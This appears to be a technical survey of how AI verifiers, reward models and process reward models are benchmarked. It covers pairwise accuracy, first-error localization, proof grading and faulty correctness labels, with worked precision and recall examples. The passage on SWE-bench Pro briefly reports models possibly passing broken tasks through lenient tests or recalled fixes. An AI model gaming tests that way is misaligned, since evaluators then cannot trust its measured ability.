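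| Benchmark | Chance level for a reward model | Leading reward model in the original paper | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 89.0% | 97.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 70.1% | 92.3% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 64.3% | 76.4% |

The two columns of results aren't exactly comparable, because *CLM-as-a-Judge* sets aside 30% of the items for calibration and may weight the sections differently. On RewardBench 2, the leader in the original paper was already a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the small rise there is probably not progress. The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are too large to be explained by these differences.

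### Every pair contains a correct answer

In a pairwise test, half of the answers are correct, so the test can't show how well a verifier performs when correct answers are rare.

Suppose a generator writes 101 answers to each of many hard problems, and exactly one answer to each problem is correct. A reward model scores all of them for best-of-n. Its pairwise accuracy is 95%, meaning that the correct answer outscores 95% of the wrong ones on average. This could happen in very different ways:

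- On every problem, five of the 100 wrong answers outscore the correct one. Best-of-n then never submits a correct answer.
- On 95% of the problems, the correct answer outscores all 100 wrong ones, and on the other 5% it outscores none. Best-of-n then submits a correct answer 95% of the time.

The two reward models would get the same score on a pairwise benchmark that used one random wrong answer per problem. What matters for best-of-n is whether the few wrong answers with extremely high scores are spread over all problems or concentrated on some of them. Comparing the correct answer with three wrong ones, as RewardBench 2 does, gives some information about this, but three is a long way from 100. (Malik and colleagues do find that its scores track best-of-n results with 16 samples, a finding that belongs with the other evidence on resampling.)

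Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the pass rate, so researchers can use it to compare reward models without agreeing on how rare correct answers should be. But they can't calculate precision from pairwise accuracy alone, because precision also depends on the pass rate.

### A hard pair is not the same as a hard problem

A pair is harder to judge when the wrong answer hides its mistake better. Lai and colleagues showed this by making JudgeBench harder without changing its questions. They used a language model to find biases in judges, such as overvaluing new or unusual information, and to rewrite the wrong answers to appeal to those biases. In a test with seven small open models, this raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points overall and by 11.1 points on math, which had been the easiest category. They then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, and checked its items with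 strong models and by hand. Four of the five leading models they tested on it did no better than guessing, even though the problems were no harder to solve than before.

The "hard" pairs in RM-Bench are hard in a similar sense, because they contain the same problems as the easy pairs and differ only in style. Pairs based on hard problems can also be easy to judge. Reward models get nearly all of RewardBench's math pairs right, even though those pairs are based on competition problems.

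The method of building pairs also removes many of the hardest problems. To make a pair, JudgeBench needs at least one correct and one wrong answer from the same model, and so do the math and code sections of RM-Bench. If the model writes k answers to a problem with pass rate p, the probability of getting both kinds is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

With ten answers per problem, for example, a problem with a 50% pass rate has a 99.8% chance of producing a pair. The chance is 9.6% at a pass rate of 1%, and only 1% at a pass rate of 0.1%. Problems that the model never solves produce no pairs. Each problem that produces a pair counts equally, so the benchmark score doesn't reflect how rare correct answers were.

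When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve the questions behind its own 350 pairs, it got 54.6% right, so the problems that remain aren't extremely hard for the generator. At a pass rate near 50%, even the mediocre verifier from the previous section, with a 10% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 90%. JudgeBench therefore includes few of the very hard problems, on which verifiers need to be most accurate.

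### Comparing two answers is not the same as checking one

A judge that is given two answers can assume that one is better. If their final results differ, it can look for the step where the answers diverge and work out which is right. A verifier in rejection sampling is given only one answer, so it has to check for any possible error, and there may be none.

Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench in two ways, by having them score each answer separately from 1 to 9 and by having them rank the two answers directly. They also tried different ways of reading the judge's output. Seeing both answers helped GPT-4o on the reasoning section, where its accuracy reached at most 88.0% with separate scores and 93.6% with direct ranking. But smaller models often did better with separate scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 79.3% of all RewardBench pairs right with separate scores and at most 74.2%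 with ranking. They suggest that comparing two answers at once takes a more capable model.

A drawback of scoring answers separately is that whole-number scores often tie. When Wang and colleagues used the judge's single most likely score and didn't ask it to reason first, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score on 17% of the pairs and Llama did so on 35%. On those tied pairs, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

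### Ranking answers doesn't set a threshold

A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still be useless for deciding which ones to accept. The usual way of training these models helps to explain why. Developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to predict which one people prefer. Lambert and colleagues give the standard formula, which can be written as

probability that answer 1 is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

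where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the model added 5 points to every answer to one prompt, its predictions for that prompt wouldn't change. Nothing in this training requires a score of 3 to mean the same thing on two different problems, and a pairwise test can't reveal whether it does.

In an invented example, a generator writes 1,000 answers to each of two problems. Its pass rate is 50% on the easy problem and 1% on the hard one. The reward model gives all answers to the hard problem higher scores, perhaps because they are longer and more technical.

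| | Correct answers | Their score | Wrong answers | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 500 | 3 | 500 | 1 |
| Hard problem | 10 | 8 | 990 | 6 |

On both problems, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Best-of-n would also pick a correct answer whenever the sample included one. But rejection sampling needs a threshold, and no single threshold separates correct answers from wrong ones on both problems.

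| Accept scores above | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 510 | 990 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 990 | 1% | 2% |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 2% |

With a threshold of 2, the reward model judges every answer to the easy problem correctly but accepts every wrong answer to the hard one. Raising the threshold to 7 corrects the errors on the hard problem, but the model then rejects every correct answer to the easy one. Using 2 for the easy problem and 7 for the hard one would remove all the errors, but finding those thresholds would require answers with known labels or some other information about each problem.

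Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the Schrödinger's cat example suggests how such a shift could arise. One extra clause raised a wrong answer's score by 0.19 points, while the scores of the correct answer and its nearly identical wrong version differed by only 0.01. If some problems tend to have longer answers than others, length alone could move their scores across a fixed threshold.

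Benchmarks can avoid this problem by requiring a separate verdict on each answer. *OSReward* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate a computer. It tests 27 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge sees the last five states of the agent's session, along with the agent's reasoning and actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The paper reports each judge's true positive and true negative rates. If these two rates stay the same on harder tasks, a reader can use them to estimate the judge's precision at any pass rate.

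## How well do models find the first error in a solution?

A verifier that rejects a wrong answer may have found the mistake or may have rejected the answer for a bad reason. Error localization tests can distinguish these cases by giving the verifier a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and asking it to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Some models do this well on competition problems, but in the hardest test so far, nearly all verifiers failed to locate the error in most of the flawed solutions.

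### A worked example

An invented problem asks for the final price of an $80 coat after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. A model writes four steps:

1. The increase is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The new price is $80 + $20 = $100.
3. The cut is also 25%, so it is also $20.
4. The final price is $100 − $20 = $80.

The first error is in step 3, because 25% of $100 is $25. The final price should be $75. A verifier gets credit only for naming step 3, even though the price in step 4 is also wrong.

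Step 4 also shows why these tests focus on the first error. Its subtraction is correct, but one of the numbers comes from an earlier mistake, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the step is wrong. It's much easier to agree that the first error is in step 3.

### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 3,400 solutions, 400 to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two datasets contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. In each subset, half of the solutions reached the correct final answer.

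One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by testing θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

For each solution, three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics separately labeled the first error, with a reference solution to help them. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth person until three gave the same label. They discarded solutions on which no three people agreed. This and a few other exclusions removed about 30% of the solutions. The harder subsets needed extra annotators more often, so the benchmark probably lacks many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

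### Why accepting everything scores zero

ProcessBench calculates two accuracies for each subset. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step (a), and the other is the share of flawless solutions in which it reports no error (b). The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2ab / (a + b).

Suppose a verifier reports no error in any of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, of which 759 are flawed and 241 are flawless. Its accuracy is 0% on the flawed solutions and 100% on the flawless ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is 0, while an ordinary average would be 50%. The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower accuracy, so a verifier with 30% on flawed solutions and 90% on flawless ones scores 45%, not 60%.

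On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 98.3% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 0.9% of the flawed ones, so its overall score was 1.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the first error in 32% of the flawed solutions but scored 1.6% overall, because it also reported errors in more than 99% of the flawless ones.

Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, although F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The accuracy on flawless solutions is the true positive rate for whole solutions. The accuracy on flawed solutions can be lower than the true negative rate, because a verifier that rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step gets no credit. ProcessBench scores therefore can't be converted into false positive rates.

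### Scores on the four subsets

The table shows ProcessBench scores from the original paper for three process reward models and four general models. The general models acted as judges and were prompted to check the solution and give the number of the first wrong step.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
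| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All seven models did much worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, lost only 11 points while Skywork-PRM-7B lost 50. The lead o1-mini has over QwQ is probably larger than these scores show, because QwQ's scores come from a majority vote over eight attempts, while o1-mini had one. When QwQ had a single attempt and always chose the most likely next word, it scored only 34.6% on Omni-MATH.

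The choice of threshold explains little of Skywork's drop. Zheng and colleagues originally set the threshold on GSM8K, and a threshold that works on easy problems may fail on hard ones because a reward model's scores can shift between problems. But choosing the best threshold for each subset separately raised Skywork's Omni-MATH score only from 21.0% to 23.1%.

Training data probably matters more. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic labels, which count a step as correct if a model can reach the right final answer from it. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on human labels, and it scored about twice as high as the other two reward models on Omni-MATH. Skywork's models also build on Qwen2.5-Math, so the base model alone doesn't explain the difference.

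The harder subsets also have longer solutions, which might explain the lower accuracy because a verifier has more steps to choose from. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) helps to rule out this explanation. It estimates that a verifier could find the first error from its position alone, without reading the mathematics, 19% of the time in GSM8K and 23% in Omni-MATH, so guessing is no harder on Omni-MATH. But when two small judges were tested on 200 flawed solutions from each subset, accuracy fell from 52% in GSM8K to 33% in Omni-MATH for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 49% to 32% for Mistral-Small-24B. On Omni-MATH, they were only about ten points better than guessing by position.

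The subsets are still a rough measure of difficulty. ProcessBench doesn't sort problems by pass rate, and Zheng and colleagues left the weaker generators out of the two hardest subsets.

### Newer reward models

Process reward models have improved a lot since 2024. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that judges each step after reading the whole solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another, RSP, and also tests the 2025 model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

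| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | 81.8 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| RSP (2026) | 73.5 | 71.5 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

The best of these is 12 points below o1-mini's average from 2024. Neither paper gives ProcessBench scores for general models released after 2024, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

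The separate accuracies for GPRM-14B show that difficulty still affects it, even though GPRM-14B and GenPRM-7B each score about the same on all four subsets.

| Verifier | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, flawless | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 96.9 | 28.2 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |
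| GPRM-14B | 62.3 | 93.4 | 72.5 | 78.3 |

GPRM-14B finds more of the first errors on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but it also wrongly reports errors in more of the error-free solutions (22%, compared with 7% on GSM8K), so its overall score changes little. Llama-3.3-70B's score drops, almost entirely because it does worse on flawed solutions.

A model trained on PRM800K, a common source of training data, could get an inflated score on the MATH subset unless its developer first removes the overlapping problems. The subset's problems come from the MATH test set, and Gan and colleagues note that PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from that test set. Zheng and colleagues removed the overlap before training their own model.

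### Hard2Verify: proofs by frontier models

ProcessBench's solutions come from models that are now old and fairly weak, and most of its problems have a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on harder material. It uses 80 problems from ten recent sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem. Removing unsuitable solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total. About 79% of these solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs, where a verifier can't simply compare a final answer with one it remembers.

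Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labeled every step, not just the first error. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

The annotators followed strict rules. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier wrong step, so steps 3 and 4 of the coat solution would both be wrong. If a step used a theorem, the theorem's conditions had to hold. If a proof said that one case was similar to another, the annotators had to check that it was.

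Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: labeling every step, accepting or rejecting the whole solution, and naming the first error. A solution counts as correct only if all of its steps are correct. They scored each task with the harmonic mean used in ProcessBench, which they call balanced F1. The table includes the best and worst scores on each task.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
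|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 7.5 |

The weak judges mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. When asked to find the first error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly reported no error in 98% of the flawless solutions, but it located the first error in only 1.3% of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 labeled 98% of the correct steps as correct, but it also labeled 86% of the wrong steps as correct.

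GPT-5, the best verifier, found only 63% of first errors when asked for them directly. Its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step and took the first step it marked wrong as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from this change, but several weaker models did worse.

Pandit and colleagues set the random-guessing baseline for this task too high, at 50, which is why they describe the process reward models as performing below it. Solutions have about nine steps on average, so a verifier that reported no error half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would be right on 50% of the flawless solutions but only 6% of the flawed ones, for a score of 10. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores well above that, but Llama-3.3-70B does not.

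Some verifiers scored far lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems may not be the only reason, because Hard2Verify also has solutions from stronger generators and stricter rules for what counts as correct. It has no easy subset that would show how much each of these differences matters.

### Accepting steps without enough justification

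To see where verifiers and people disagreed, Pandit and colleagues read the output of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on several olympiad problems. They found that the model repeatedly accepted claims that the solutions had only partly proved.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it and didn't mention the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted that step too.

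Two examples from one verifier can't show how common this is. Pandit and colleagues link the examples to weak verifiers' tendency to accept almost every step, but they don't count how many of the wrongly accepted steps lacked justification and how many contained false statements. The two kinds of error may need different fixes. A verifier can catch a false equation by plugging in a number, as QwQ did, but an unproved claim may well be true, in which case a numerical check could make it look more convincing.

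### Grading whole proofs

Proof-grading benchmarks compare a model's score for a complete proof with an expert's score, usually on the IMO's seven-point scale. They allow partial credit but don't require the grader to locate an error.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks that includes basic and advanced proof problems. Scores from its automatic grader had a correlation with expert scores of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. As expected, the correlation was lower on the advanced problems, but only slightly. Across 170 internal models, the correlation was 0.87.

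These correlations compare the total scores of different models, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the grader scores a single proof. If a grader gave every proof one point too many, the correlation would still be perfect, but some failing proofs would pass. Scores that are too high and scores that are too low can also cancel out in a model's total. The figures show that the grader can rank models about as well as experts do, but a verifier has to decide whether to accept each proof.

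*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving olympiad problems, warns that the automatic grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI, so it treats expert grades as the gold standard. Experts also graded the proofs from one full run with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without seeing the automatic scores, and their grades were highly consistent with those scores.

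IMO-Bench also includes IMO-GradingBench, which tests graders on individual proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses data of this kind, with 1,000 human-scored proofs for 30 problems. A proof passes if it scores at least six points out of seven, and the main measure is how often the judge and the human agree on whether it passes. This task is closer to what a verifier does, but agreement, like plain accuracy, can be high for a judge that fails every proof if most of the proofs are bad. The judges also see a correct solution, which a verifier wouldn't have for an unsolved problem.

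Experts don't always agree, which limits how well any model can match them. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Sometimes the second person to grade a solution marked it wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists.

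### What step labels add to a verdict

Locating an error is harder than noticing that there is one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 78% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify but identified the right step in only 28%. It rejected the other 50% for at least partly the wrong reason. A test that scores only the overall verdict would give it full credit for these, even though a verifier that flags valid steps as errors might also reject correct solutions. This model rejected 44% of the flawless solutions.

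The same gap appears outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the actions of AI agents that use software tools. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the strongest judge tested, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. One suggested reason is that an early mistake causes later ones, which are easier to see than the original.

Step labels expose bad reasoning behind a correct final answer. They can also help with repairs, since a generator given the location of its first error can keep the steps before it and rewrite the rest.

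However, someone who only needs to choose among complete solutions may care more about how well a model judges whether a whole solution is correct. GPT-5 was much better at this than at finding the first error. It accepted 86% of the flawless solutions in Hard2Verify and 6.3% of the flawed ones. If those rates stayed the same on a problem with a 1% pass rate, only about 12% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. The 6.3% figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten accepted solutions out of 158 flawed ones, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

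Judging every step also risks rejecting long solutions that are correct, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a solution. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps. If its false alarms were independent, a flawless nine-step solution would pass only 59% of the time. GPT-5 actually accepted 86% of the flawless solutions, probably because its false alarms were concentrated in a few of them.

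### What step labels miss

Errors of omission don't fit well into numbered steps. If a proof never considers negative numbers, it has no sentence about them to mark wrong. By convention, Hard2Verify's annotators mark the last step wrong if the whole proof leaves out a case. If the gap is in the proof of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result. A verifier could therefore identify the missing case but get no credit because it marked the step where the proof divides into cases. ProcessBench also counts missing conditions and justifications as errors, but its annotators didn't record the type of each error, so it has no separate score for omissions.

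The boundaries between steps are also partly arbitrary. If steps 2 and 3 of the coat solution were combined, the correct label would change and a verifier would have fewer wrong steps to choose from. Models divide their solutions very differently, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new breaks in every solution. This made the steps more uniform, but another model might have put the breaks elsewhere. Pandit and colleagues asked the models that wrote the solutions to mark their own steps, and removed solutions that had only a few long steps.

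Finally, a solution can recover from its first error. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice that it fails and replace it. Gan and colleagues point out that many reward models nevertheless treat everything after the first error as invalid. Their model, RSP, instead estimates two probabilities at each step: the probability that the step breaks a valid solution (α) and the probability that it repairs an invalid one (β). If the solution was valid with probability v before the step, the probability afterwards is

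v(1 − α) + (1 − v)β.

For example, suppose a solution is probably invalid (v = 0.2) and the next step seems to correct the mistake (α = 0.05, β = 0.7). The probability that the solution is now valid is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.75. When Gan and colleagues removed the possibility of repair, RSP's average score on ProcessBench fell by only 1.3 points, but its accuracy when guiding a search for solutions fell by 3.3 points. The aim of a search is to reach a correct answer, so an early mistake matters less if a later step fixes it.

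## How far can the correctness labels be trusted on hard problems?

To measure a verifier's accuracy, researchers need each answer labeled as correct or incorrect. They usually get these labels by comparing final answers with an answer key, running unit tests or asking experts. All three methods produce some wrong labels, and usually more of them on hard problems. When correct answers are rare, even a few wrong labels can make a verifier look much better or worse than it is.

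### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Most math datasets count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key, even if the reasoning is unsound. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with the correct final answer had flawed reasoning.

| Subset | Solutions with the correct final answer | Flawed solutions among these | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
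| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Among solutions with correct final answers, the share that were flawed was higher on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions. But this share is a false discovery rate, so it would rise even if flawed solutions were no more likely to reach the right answer on hard problems than on easy ones, because sound solutions are rarer on hard problems. ProcessBench can't show how much of the rise this explains, because Zheng and colleagues decided in advance how many solutions with correct and incorrect final answers to include. Some of the flaws may also be minor, since the annotators counted missing justifications as errors.

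On Omni-MATH, a verifier that judged the reasoning in these solutions perfectly would accept the 241 flawless ones and reject the 259 that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A researcher who used final answers as labels would count those 259 as false rejections and report a recall of 48%. Under the same labels, a verifier that checked only the final answer would appear perfect, although more than half of the solutions it accepted would be flawed.

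### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests are often less reliable on hard programming problems because the mistakes in programs are harder to trigger. One contest problem gives the heights of a row of squares and asks for the longest series of moves to the right that never goes uphill. A simple program starts from each square in turn and counts the moves. If the heights are random, each count ends after a few squares, so the program is fast. But if there are 100,000 squares in descending order, the program needs about five billion steps and exceeds the time limit.

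*HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *HardTestGen*) presents a method for writing tests that catch such programs. GPT-4o writes small programs that generate test inputs, some designed to make a particular wrong approach fail. The expected outputs come from human-written solutions known to be correct.

The table compares the precision of the paper's tests with that of automatically generated tests from two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests. Official tests or submissions to the contest website determined which programs were really correct. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a programming website, not from pass rates.

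| Programs judged | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 1 | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 2 | 76% | 64% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 3 | 54% | 39% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 4 and above | 18% | 11% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, level 4 and above | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Human programmers, level 4 and above | 62% | 57% | 64% |

On the hardest problems, most of the Qwen programs that passed the older tests were wrong. Precision was much higher for GPT-4o's programs, probably in large part because a larger share of all its programs were correct. The Qwen figures for this level are also uncertain, because the recall of the three sets of tests was 90%, 100% and 95%, all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 correct programs.

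The 2025 version of the paper reports a "false positive rate" of over 90% for TACO's tests on difficult problems. This is probably a false discovery rate (the share of accepted programs that are wrong), because He and colleagues evaluate tests by precision and recall. Their 2026 results support this reading. For each correct Qwen program at the hardest level, TACO's tests accepted about four wrong programs, while CodeContests' tests accepted about eight from the same pool. TACO's tests therefore accepted at most about half of the wrong programs.

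The labels' error rate also depends heavily on whether slow programs count as wrong. The AlphaCode developers reported a false discovery rate of only 4% for CodeContests, but He and colleagues note that another 46% of the programs that pass its tests give correct outputs too slowly to pass the human-written tests.

### Tests and answer keys that reject correct answers

Labels can also be too strict. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a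 function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% figure covers only the audited problems, which OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Overly strict tests are one reason for such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it excluded any problem that o3 always passed thanks to weak tests.

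OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

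This audit did find some lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. They were the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' for 4.1%. Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so if the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least 105 of them. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what strict tests required, or remembered the original fix. OpenAI found evidence of memory in SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 recalled a project's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not mention.

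Expert answer keys have similar flaws. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced a benchmark of very hard math problems with answers that a program can check. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

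The benchmark changed between the reviews, and the reviews may have used different standards, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so reviewers would need a lot of time to solve each one independently.

Errors weren't more common in Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch corrected or removed 38% of Tier 4 problems (19 of 50) and 43% of problems in the other tiers (128 of 300). However, it removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, perhaps because errors in very hard problems are more difficult to fix.

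A wrong answer key or an overly strict test can also make an ordinary problem look hard. If the key or test rejects every correct answer, the measured pass rate is zero. Researchers who select the problems with the lowest pass rates will therefore also select many that have faulty keys or tests.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. The similar rankings are reassuring for comparisons between generators, but less so for tests of verifiers. If the answer key is wrong, a verifier that accepts the true answer is scored as making a false positive, and one that accepts the key's answer is scored as correct.

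### How wrong labels distort precision and recall

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers to a set of hard problems, and 100 (1%) of them are correct. If all 100 are labeled correct, but so are 1% of the 9,900 wrong answers, which is 99, then about half of the 199 answers labeled correct are wrong. Labels have the same precision problem as verifiers because they also come from a verifier.

Now suppose a researcher uses labels like these to evaluate a strict verifier, which accepts 90% of the correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. Its true precision and recall are both 90%. The table shows what the researcher would measure with different labels. In the third row, the verifier also accepts every wrong answer that the labels mark as correct, so its true precision is below 90%.

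| Labels | True precision | Measured precision | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pass 1% of wrong answers, unrelated to the verifier's errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Pass 1% of wrong answers, all of which the verifier also accepts | 45% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Fail 20% of correct answers, unrelated to the verifier's errors | 90% | 72% | 90% | 90% |

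In the second row, the verifier correctly rejects nearly all of the 99 mislabeled answers, but the researcher counts these rejections as false. Precision barely changes because the verifier accepts few wrong answers, and hardly any of those are labeled correct. In the third row, the verifier makes the same mistakes as the labels, so the researcher counts its mistakes as successes. This could happen if developers trained the verifier on the same kind of labels, or if it only compares final answers.

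Two formulas give the direction of the bias in general. Let w be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and let g be the share of the mislabeled ones that the verifier accepts. If the verifier is equally likely to accept a correct answer whether or not the labels pass it, then

measured recall = wt + (1 − w)g,

where t is the true recall. Measured recall is too low if the verifier accepts the mislabeled answers less often than correct ones, and too high if it accepts them more often. The bias disappears if the two rates are equal. It also becomes negligible if w is close to 1, which happens when the labels pass a much smaller share of wrong answers than the pass rate.

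For precision, let d be the share of the correct answers accepted by the verifier that the labels fail, and let h be the share of the wrong answers it accepts that the labels pass. If P is the true precision, then

measured precision = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)h.

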